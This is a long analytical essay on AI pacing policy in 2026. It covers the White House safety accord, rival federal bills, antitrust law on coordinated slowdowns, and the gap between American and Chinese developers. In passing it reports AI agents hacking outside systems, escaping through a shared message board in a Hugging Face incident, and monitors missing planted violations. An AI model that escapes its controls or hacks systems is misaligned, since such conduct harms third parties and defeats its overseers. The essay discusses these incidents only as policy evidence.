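Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The document's own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reproduces much of the text. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Zuckerberg for Meta. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Jensen Huang, who heads Nvidia, also signed.

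News reports seem to disagree about the number of signatories because they count different things. Six companies signed, and Trump's signature brings the total to seven. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) names only five executives, leaving out Musk, because it lists the people who attended the meeting.

The companies agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits:

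1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training as well as deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
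4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards and update them as models improve. This is the closest they have come to creating a body like the nuclear operators' institute, though they have not said how they would adopt a standard or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

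The accord does not cover pacing. It sets no limit on capability, on the speed of research or on how much of the research AI may do, and it does not require a company to stop if an auditor finds that its controls have failed. A signatory could hand all its research to AI and double its rate of progress while fully observing the four layers. In this respect the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments, which included a promise not to build a model whose risks were too high. The accord is stricter about outside auditors and the board, which the Seoul signatories could arrange largely as they chose.

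Those parts are valuable. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If those warnings had gone straight to an independent committee, the executives could not have dismissed them so easily. The committee would still have had to be willing to overrule the company's leaders.

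The accord signed by Trump and six AI companies contains no penalties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding, compared it to a constitution, and said AI companies should police themselves. But no court exists to interpret the accord, and a company can leave by no longer complying.

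A company that breaks a promise to a president may still be punished, even if the agreement specifies no penalty. The administration had already restricted several frontier models that year, so a company might reasonably fear the consequences of embarrassing the White House. But that fear is a poor substitute for a written penalty, because officials could punish a company that had kept the accord and overlook a breach by one they liked, and companies could not rely on it to predict one another's behaviour.

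The administration has also preferred voluntary arrangements elsewhere. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes a June order that encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts. Early access helps defenders prepare for a new model, but by then the developer has finished training it and may have used it internally for weeks.

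On the day of the accord, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. A few days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would also be members. A body of senior officials could be influential in negotiations with the companies, but its members answer to the president, so its priorities could change whenever his do.

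### Two bills for Congress

A federal statute could add penalties and bind every developer in the United States, even those that had signed nothing. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing privately to members of Congress. The company confirmed the draft was its own and told reporters it represented proposals it had been promoting since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

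Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators would examine each developer and its models, and would have to report any such danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The department would then have to persuade a federal court. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that no other agency or official could suspend a model.

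The main rival is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Hashim (2026) compares the two in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Required, but they can certify themselves | Required, with standards and licences |
| Blocking a model | Only through a court, which owes no deference to the department or the evaluators | Easier than under the draft |
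| State laws on frontier AI | Mostly overridden, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Mostly overridden, without that further ban |
| Company security, escapes and automated research | Better provisions, in Hashim's view | Weaker provisions |
| Position in autumn 2026 | A draft that Anthropic had promised to revise | Before Congress |

Letting evaluators work without a licence would be a serious weakness. The developer could choose and pay its evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Even an evaluator whose reports were accurate could win business by asking for less access than its competitors.

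The rule for blocking a model would work badly for loss of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so the government could have blocked their model only by proving that something far worse was imminent. Or suppose testers find that a company's monitors miss half of all planted violations, and they estimate a 5% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe within the year. The expected damage is $5 billion, five times the $1 billion threshold, but a judge could decide that a catastrophe with a 5% chance of happening is not imminent and let the company continue.

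The draft would also require the court to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that it would not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone. He thinks the bill would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

Anthropic had an understandable reason to want a judge involved. The administration had forced it to suspend two models that summer, and Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman". An official who could halt any model alone could use that power to punish a critic. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, concluded that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government unable to enforce rules against anyone. Congress could address both fears by letting an agency suspend a model immediately but briefly, and giving the company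 a quick hearing before a judge. The Federal Aviation Administration already has a similar power to issue emergency orders that take effect at once and can be appealed.

The draft left out pacing, so neither the criticism nor the reply had much to do with it. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that some ideas, including those in Amodei's September essay, were so new that the company was still working out "if or how" to turn them into policy language. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that nobody circulates their ideal bill, but objects that a weak draft from the company most associated with safety becomes the starting point for everyone else's compromise.

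Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would rewrite it. The company seems to have moved further since, as Amodei's November principles include a speed limit and a power to block training inside a company, neither of which was in the draft. Anthropic has promised fuller proposals on pacing by 15 January 2027.

Neither bill had become law by early December, and unpassed bills expire when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Anthropic's proposals on pacing will therefore reach a new Congress, in which the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill.

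### Should companies set their own limits?

The companies most likely to write the terms also have the most money at stake. Basu reports that in its leaked share prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". At $2 trillion, a limit that cut the company's value by 5% would cost its owners $100 billion. Karpf argues that the industry cannot restrain itself, citing this conflict and Amodei's decision not to delay the share sale.

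OpenAI has reacted differently to the same conflict. Altman said in September that it would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", in effect admitting that public shareholders might make such decisions harder. But the company was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Those investors want growth too, so the delay removes only some of the pressure.

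The signers of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, made the same complaint about Anthropic. The statement was published on 18 November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares. The signers called the company "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments. The Next Web reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

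The statement is good evidence that many informed people do not trust Anthropic to judge its own safety. It is weaker evidence of what they want instead, because the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. Someone in the second group may think Anthropic hypocritical and still oppose any limit. The statement is also not evidence against a joint limit itself. If Anthropic is unsafe, that is a reason to have someone else enforce a limit on both Anthropic and its rivals.

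Critics also fear that the leaders would use limits to protect their position. Whether they could depends on the kind of limit. Suppose company A scores 76 on some scale of capability and B scores 70. If the agreement caps everyone at 78, A soon has to stop and B can catch up. If it holds everyone to a gain of 2 points a month, A stays 6 points ahead for as long as the agreement lasts. Amodei's proposed waiting period lies somewhere in between, since it delays a company most when its new model would have helped most. The critics' concern therefore applies most to rules that limit speed, since a cap on capability would restrict the leader more than anyone else.

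Compliance costs can protect large companies from smaller competitors even when the limit itself does not. Anthropic's planned spending on its work with Accenture averages about $200 million a year, which is less than 0.5% of its revenue but would be half the revenue of a start-up that took in $400 million. A law could reduce this problem by applying only to companies near the frontier, as Amodei proposes, and by requiring companies to pay for evaluators through a common fund, with contributions based on company size.

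The remaining complaint is that nobody elected these companies. Decisions about how capable AI should become affect people who will never buy a share or use a chatbot, and those people had no part in writing the proposals. Many of them would probably prefer a slower pace. In a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times. But a company that slows down because it thinks the public would approve is still making the decision itself, and can reverse it without consulting the public.

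Giving the decision to government does not fully answer this. The Straits Times also reports that people who run or fund AI companies made some of the biggest personal donations of 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports Trump. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife had given the committee $25 million. The accord came out of a lunch at the White House, not a vote in Congress. A statute has a better claim to a public mandate because legislators debate it in the open and voters can remove them, although companies lobby over statutes too.

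### Voluntary steps first, law afterwards

Defenders of voluntary action reply that the companies cannot wait for a legislature. California's governor vetoed a stronger AI safety bill in September 2024, and the state took another year to pass the law it has now. If Amodei is roughly right that a dangerous swarm of agents could appear within a year, a company would be irresponsible to do nothing until Congress acted, whatever its conflicts of interest.

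The companies also know things that legislators do not. Until OpenAI published its pretraining results, no outsider could have drawn the curve that Pachocki wants to base limits on. This is a good reason for companies to supply the evidence and help design the tests, but it gives them no special right to decide how much risk everyone else should bear. Drug companies run trials of their own medicines, but a regulator decides whether the results are good enough.

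Voluntary practices can become law. Anthropic published the first company safety policy in 2023, the Seoul signatories promised to write their own in 2024, and California's 2025 law required large frontier developers to have them. Companies there can now be fined for breaking their own policies. The early voluntary work gave legislators a tested model that they might not have been able to invent themselves.

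California's law makes it harder for developers to break their promises quietly, because they must publish a policy and follow it, but it lets them decide what to promise. They choose the thresholds and can change the policy if they publish the new version with their reasons. Both federal bills would override the law, so even this limited enforcement could disappear unless Congress replaced it with something at least as strong.

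Voluntary steps can also take the place of a law. The White House accord says that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", but David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were already "accepting responsibility". An official who agrees with Sacks has no reason to ask Congress for more.

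Companies could make that outcome less likely by putting an end date on a voluntary agreement and saying publicly what law should replace it, starting with the four layers. A signatory that intends to comply would lose little if a law required those controls and audits and fined companies that neglected them, and it would gain some protection against a rival that had signed without intending to comply.

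## What competition law allows rivals to agree

Until a statute requires developers to slow down, any agreement between them to do so must comply with competition law, which forbids agreements between rivals that restrict competition. Customers benefit when companies compete to improve their products, so an agreement to improve them more slowly can be illegal even if the companies never discuss prices and want to prevent a disaster.

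### The American rule

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would outlaw most business contracts, so courts read it as a ban on unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can respond that it also helps competition, and the court then asks whether a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

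Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", meaning without hearing any justification. These include price-fixing, the best-known example, and agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

The category has exceptions. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), which Felstead cites for the general rule, the body that runs American college sports had limited how many football games its members could televise. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason anyway, because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some things, but it still struck the limit down. Developers would find it harder to claim the same treatment, because they already build and sell models without any such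 agreement.

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company that slows down on its own, as OpenAI did in August, does not break it. A company that slows down by agreement can face the federal government, the states and its own customers in court, and customers who win receive three times their loss. Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month for a chatbot, and a court finds that a year-long slowdown made the service worth 5% less than it would have been. Each customer has lost $12, or $120 million in total, so the companies owe $360 million. The customers can collect the whole sum from any one of the companies.

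### The European rule

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements that limit or control "technical development", which fairly describes pacing. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only indispensable restrictions, and leaves substantial competition in the market.

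A conditional limit could plausibly meet the first three conditions. Safer models are better products, users benefit from them, and companies can argue that none of them would hold back without the others. The last condition is harder to meet, because an effective limit has to include every leading developer, and capability is much of what they compete on. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies, and the European Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover if they are wrong.

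The Commission has punished an agreement to hold technology back. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. The three had agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid, and so avoided competing to clean better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The precedent is not exact, because AI developers would be holding back a dangerous technology rather than a cleaner one. But it shows that the Commission can find an infringement even if the companies never discussed prices. The Commission also told the carmakers that some of their cooperation was acceptable, such as standardising the opening through which drivers fill the tank.

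The most detailed European study, Hua and Belfield's *AI & Antitrust* (2021), examines fourteen forms of cooperation between AI companies, including sharing windfall profits and assisting a rival in order to end a race. It concludes that several could infringe Article 101. One example of the difficulty is OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful rival and start helping it. The promise is unilateral until the rival accepts the help, when it becomes an agreement between the two that leaves customers with one fewer competitor.

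### The engineers who would not bid

Developers who agreed to slow down would want to argue in an American court that racing is dangerous. The Supreme Court refused to consider that kind of argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare bids. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and endanger the public. In a passage that Felstead quotes, the Court called this argument "a frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

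The trial court had made no finding on whether competitive bidding led to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court did not ask for one. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition is good, and an industry that disagreed had to persuade Congress. The Court added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

Developers could therefore present the full record of the Hugging Face incident to defend a pacing agreement, and a court could still rule it irrelevant because it shows only that competition does harm. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court again declined to excuse a restraint because of social aims unrelated to competition.

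Felstead thinks a court might treat monitored pauses triggered by test results more leniently, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. The point about outsiders is weaker than it looks, because a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and that did not persuade the Court in 1978. The scale of the harm is a real difference, but the Court's reasoning did not depend on scale.

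Developers could make a better defence by presenting a conditional limit as a quality standard, rather than claiming that competition is dangerous. The Court accepted that professional rules can sometimes promote competition, and courts assess such rules under the rule of reason. Customers cannot easily judge a model's safety, so a shared standard would give companies a reason to compete on safeguards. This defence suits a limit that lifts for any company whose monitors catch 95% of planted violations. It offers little support for a rule that no company may gain more than 2 points a month, because that rule works only by slowing competition.

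### Five arrangements from least to most risky

No court has ruled on any of the arrangements below in frontier AI, so the ranking is a judgement from the general rules.

| What the companies do | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share incident reports | Low | Each company can still build and sell what it likes |
| Adopt a common test | Low to moderate | Buyers can compare products, but members could write the test to shut out a smaller rival |
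| Publish parallel promises | Moderate | Separate decisions are legal, but a court may infer an agreement from promises that answer one another |
| Agree not to train past a limit | High | Rivals jointly restrict development, though for a stated safety reason |
| Agree on release dates | Very high | Customers wait longer for every product, safe or not |

Companies that share incident reports with rivals should describe what went wrong but leave out any effect on their release dates. The sentence "Our agents escaped through a shared message board" helps a rival protect its systems. If the report adds "So our next model will be two months late," the rival learns that it can compete less hard.

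Companies can probably use common tests lawfully if each remains free to ignore the results, but lawyers may still advise caution. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that OpenAI and Anthropic limited their 2025 joint safety evaluation to models they had already released, and that antitrust concerns may constrain work on unreleased ones. It quotes Anthropic as saying that more clarity "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". Companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to hide unreleased models from rivals, so the law may not be the main obstacle.

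The legal risk of a limit on training depends on how companies bind themselves to it. Felstead examines the versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. A formal agreement to stop risks outright condemnation. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still halt another's work. To prove that an agreement exists, a plaintiff would use the same commitments, notices, checks and penalties that make a pause effective.

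Agreeing on release dates is worse because the safety justification is weak. An agreement not to launch before March would delay even a model that has passed every test, and would still let a company run a dangerous model internally until then.

### A lawsuit built on public statements

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his plan, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and call the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

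*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept each company's right to slow down on its own but object to "collective restraint", which they say reduces the value of their subscriptions. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They cite the July letter from frontier companies' employees as an early sign of coordination.

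The weakest point in the plaintiffs' case is the agreement itself. The rival leaders endorsed a slower pace without committing to any limit, so it is hard to say what would break the agreement or how much a subscriber has lost because of it. The plaintiffs' best evidence may be that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed three days after the essay that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The subject of that work matters a great deal, because writing a common test is much safer than choosing a common pace.

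The suit may also lead companies' lawyers to advise against asking in public whether a plan is legal. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver, and the plaintiffs cite this as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating.

### Ways to make an agreement lawful

Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks developers have more room for joint safety work than the argument about a waiver suggests. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he points to existing routes that offer different degrees of protection. The table compares the main American ones.

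| Route | Protection from federal agencies | Protection from private suits | Could it cover a limit on training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Partial | Partial | Doubtful |
| Registered joint research | Partial | Actual losses instead of triple | No |
| Advance letter | Yes in practice, while it stands | None | If the agency agrees |
| Statutory exemption | Yes | Yes | If Congress words it that way |
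| Legal duty to stop | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Standards bodies let rivals meet under rules on openness, balanced membership and appeals. A 2004 law requires courts to judge these bodies under the rule of reason and lowers the damages they can owe if they notify the authorities, but it does not extend those protections to the companies taking part. Courts have also punished members who abused the process. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court refused the steel companies antitrust immunity, even though they claimed to be worried about fire.

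The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which Congress has since broadened, gives similar protection to joint research. It would suit a shared project on monitoring tools, but it generally excludes agreements that restrict members' research outside the project, such as a limit on training.

Companies can also ask the government in advance whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement. The Justice Department answers in business review letters, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issues advisory opinions. During the pandemic in 2020, both agencies promised to answer urgent health requests within a week. A favourable letter would help developers, who could describe their plan once and learn which parts worry the government. But it would not bind the states or private plaintiffs, so it would not have stopped the *Buist* suit.

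The agencies could instead publish general guidance. They withdrew their old guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked for clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity, and the Mercatus Center wants guidance to cover standards and safety testing. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) proposes starting from an information-sharing safe harbour that the agencies created for health care in 1996.

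That starting point would not help much with verification. The 1996 rule required a third party to manage the exchange and the data to be more than three months old. Each published figure needed at least five contributors, none accounting for more than a quarter of it, and enough aggregation to hide individual companies' figures. Berkowitz counted only four leading frontier developers, fewer than the five contributors required. More importantly, a company deciding whether to hold back needs to know whether a particular rival is over the limit now, and the rule was designed to hide that.

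Congress could go further by creating an exemption, which an earlier Lawfare article suggested modelling on the one for companies that share information about cyber threats. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced in July, would exempt sharing information about the risks of frontier models, including theft and attempts to copy a model by questioning it systematically. The American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2026) lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors for the House version. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. The idea may have attracted both parties because sharing warnings is very different from agreeing to slow down.

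A law requiring developers to stop at a given threshold would remove most of the antitrust problem, as Felstead points out, because obeying a legal duty is not a conspiracy. Official approval without a legal basis offers much less protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a scheme to raise prices by showing that federal officials had tacitly approved it. The White House accord, whose signatories plan to write safety standards together, therefore does not by itself protect them from antitrust liability.

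The Defense Production Act lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence with government approval, and gives them a defence against antitrust claims over actions taken under those agreements. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the purpose. In 2020, officials used the act to let medical equipment suppliers coordinate. Using it to hold production back would be new, and a court might not accept it.

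An American exemption would not bind the European Commission, which can act against foreign companies whose agreement restricts competition in Europe. The Commission can issue informal guidance letters on novel questions, so developers would do well to consult both American and European authorities.

### What officials and companies have said

Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Altman replied that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. Both can be right, because embedded evaluators and common tests probably need no exemption, while a joint cap on training probably does.

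The Trump administration reacted coldly. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, whereas Amodei had publicly described a narrow waiver.

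Two influential Republican senators were blunter in opposing an antitrust exemption. *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026) quotes Josh Hawley as saying "absolutely not", on the grounds that three or four of the most powerful companies in history would use it to collude. Ted Cruz accused AI executives of trying to lock in a monopoly and said that anyone about to destroy the world should stop. His advice is fair, but it does not address the companies' argument that stopping alone would let a less careful rival take the lead.

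Antitrust specialists are almost as wary of an exemption, though less hostile to cooperation. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from a panel of experts. Most opposed an exemption, and the most common view was that existing law is adequate but guidance would help. One expert wanted regulation instead of cooperation, arguing that developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public. Another warned that even guidance should not weigh safety against lost competition, since the engineers' case arguably forbids it.

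Trust in the agencies is also low. One expert on the panel recommended a business review letter but wished they had more confidence in the people who would write it. Lina Khan said Ferguson, her successor, had made clear that Trump alone decides what the FTC does, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). If so, a company could lose its protection by falling out with the president.

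### Could safety be cover for a cartel?

Suppose two companies share a market equally, and each spends $10 billion a year on new models, mainly to keep up with the other. They agree to halve both their spending and the pace of development. Neither loses customers, and each keeps an extra $5 billion a year. Customers still pay the same price, but the product improves half as fast. To an outsider, this agreement looks the same as one made sincerely to reduce loss-of-control risk.

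Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion could be justified even if no one is lying, because an executive can believe in the danger and still prefer the safety measures that cost the company least. One of the Chamber's experts points to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

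The opposite risk is that companies avoid cooperation that would clearly do good. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint testing and information sharing that could reduce catastrophic risks. In 2026 he still opposed a general exemption and asked for a narrow mechanism with conditions to exclude ordinary collusion.

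Some conditions for an exemption follow from the example. It could exclude agreements on prices, customers and release dates, and expire unless Congress renewed it. An outside evaluator could collect sensitive data and tell the companies only which of them had exceeded the limit. The companies could publish the agreement and admit any developer that met its terms, so that it was not limited to the leading companies. They could also be required to show that the money saved went into safety work, a condition the two companies in the example would not meet.

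An exemption should require someone other than the members to write and mark the test for lifting the limit. A company that wants to race would prefer an easy test, while one that profits from a slow pace would prefer a test that nobody passes. Each company that passes should be free to go ahead at once, without waiting for its rivals, because a cartel cannot hold together if any member may leave by proving that its model is safe.

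## Developers and countries outside the agreement

An agreement to slow down binds only the companies that join it. Its wider effect depends on how far behind the outsiders are and whether they could continue to progress as quickly without help from the leaders.

### Four kinds of outsider

A frontier company that refuses to join does the most damage, because it is already as advanced as the members. If three companies slowed to half speed and a fourth continued at full speed, the fourth would be six months' progress ahead after a year. Its refusal could also lead the others to race, as in the Stag Hunt. But a national law could make it comply, because courts can reach its staff, offices and customers.

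A new entrant is harder to plan for. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier champions with a "rotating cast of dozens" in China. Hardly anyone had heard of the Chinese developer DeepSeek before early 2025, when its success wiped $1 trillion off American technology shares. An agreement written a year earlier that listed its members by name would probably have left DeepSeek out. A law can cover companies that don't exist yet by applying to anyone who passes a threshold. A strict limit might also lead frustrated researchers to leave and start companies that it did not cover.

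A developer can ignore another country's law unless it needs that country's customers, money or chips. To influence it, other governments have to negotiate with its home government or withhold something the developer needs.

The last group is anyone running an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters for others to download. These users are too numerous to sign an agreement, and the developer cannot recall the model. The largest such model is Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, so running Kimi K3 takes a cluster of expensive chips. Cloud companies that rent out such clusters could therefore notice some misuse, but smaller open models need much less hardware.

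### How far the followers trail

Epoch AI uses its capabilities index to measure the gap as a length of time. Other estimates give it as a percentage difference in performance. Caixin Global (2026) reports one from Stanford University, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports one from Bloomberg Intelligence, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a third, from October.

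| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models on its index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on its index | 4 months on average, or 8 points |
| Stanford, April 2026 | The top American and Chinese models | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, June 2026 | American and Chinese models | 6%, down from 9% in May |
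| China Daily, October 2026 | The top American and Chinese models | About 3%, "the lowest on record" |

The percentages cannot all be on the same scale, because Stanford had reported a smaller gap six months before the supposed record. They also don't measure how long catching up would take, which is what matters for pacing.

However, the newest estimate, from late November, is that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind (Ahmed, 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). The pressures Ahmed lists include a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the answers of a better one) and export controls, which restrict what companies may sell abroad.

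How close a model appears to the leading ones can depend on who chooses the tests. On the 35 benchmarks published by its developer, Moonshot, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. It ranked third, behind both, on an independent index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

All these figures cover models that outsiders can test. The leaders also have stronger unreleased models, so the gap between what the two sides use in their own research could be larger. Four to nine months is a reasonable working range for the gap.

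### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the leaders are six months ahead. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, so this lead equals 7 points. Suppose also that the leaders score 150 and the followers 143. If the leaders then slow to half speed and the followers do not, the leaders will gain 7 points over the next twelve months and the followers 14, and both will score 157.

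In general, if *L* is the lead in months of progress, *f* the followers' speed and *r* the leaders' speed (with 1 as full speed), then

months until the lead closes = *L* / (*f* − *r*)

Suppose the leading developers are six months ahead and slow to half speed while the followers continue at full speed. The followers catch up after twelve months, in which the leaders make six months' progress, so the leaders gain six months for safety work. Slowing to three-quarters speed would also gain them six months, since the lead would last 24 months and they would make 18 months' progress in that time. As long as the followers keep going at full speed, the leaders can gain only as much time as they were ahead.

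A lead of four to nine months is too short to provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain from pacing. To gain a full year without being overtaken, the leaders would need a longer lead or slower followers.

The followers may slow down anyway if they depend on the leaders. The table still assumes a six-month lead and leaders moving at half speed.

| The followers' position | Their speed | Lead closes after | Time the leaders have gained by then |
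|---|---|---|---|
| They need nothing from the leaders | 100% | 12 months | 6 months |
| Half their progress comes from copying the leaders | 75% | 24 months | 12 months |
| They do not copy, but a shortage of chips holds them back | 60% | 60 months | 30 months |
| They can only copy, six months behind | 50% after six months | Never | No limit |

In the last row, the followers spend the first six months copying what the leaders did before the slowdown. This halves the lead to three months' progress, but from then on both groups move at half speed and the lead stays the same.

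There is some evidence that Chinese companies have copied American models. According to the Associated Press (2026), the FBI and two other American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai on 8 September 2026 of distilling leading American models since at least late 2024. China rejected the accusation. Even if true, it does not show how much of the companies' progress came from distillation rather than their own research. *America First*, an essay on the Substack newsletter MTS Live, argues that pacing American companies would probably slow open models elsewhere too, but its author calls this speculation.

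The same essay describes a scenario in which American companies preserve their lead by slowing public releases more than internal work. That would deprive followers of models to copy, but would do much less to prevent a loss of control during a company's internal tests.

CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He has also said that the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. But the present gap already reflects the controls in force, so governments would have to make the chip shortage worse to move the followers from the first row of the table towards the third.

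The arithmetic also assumes that the leaders keep their unused methods secret. If someone stole the methods they had accumulated under a limit, the followers could catch up much sooner.

### Would slowing down hand China the lead?

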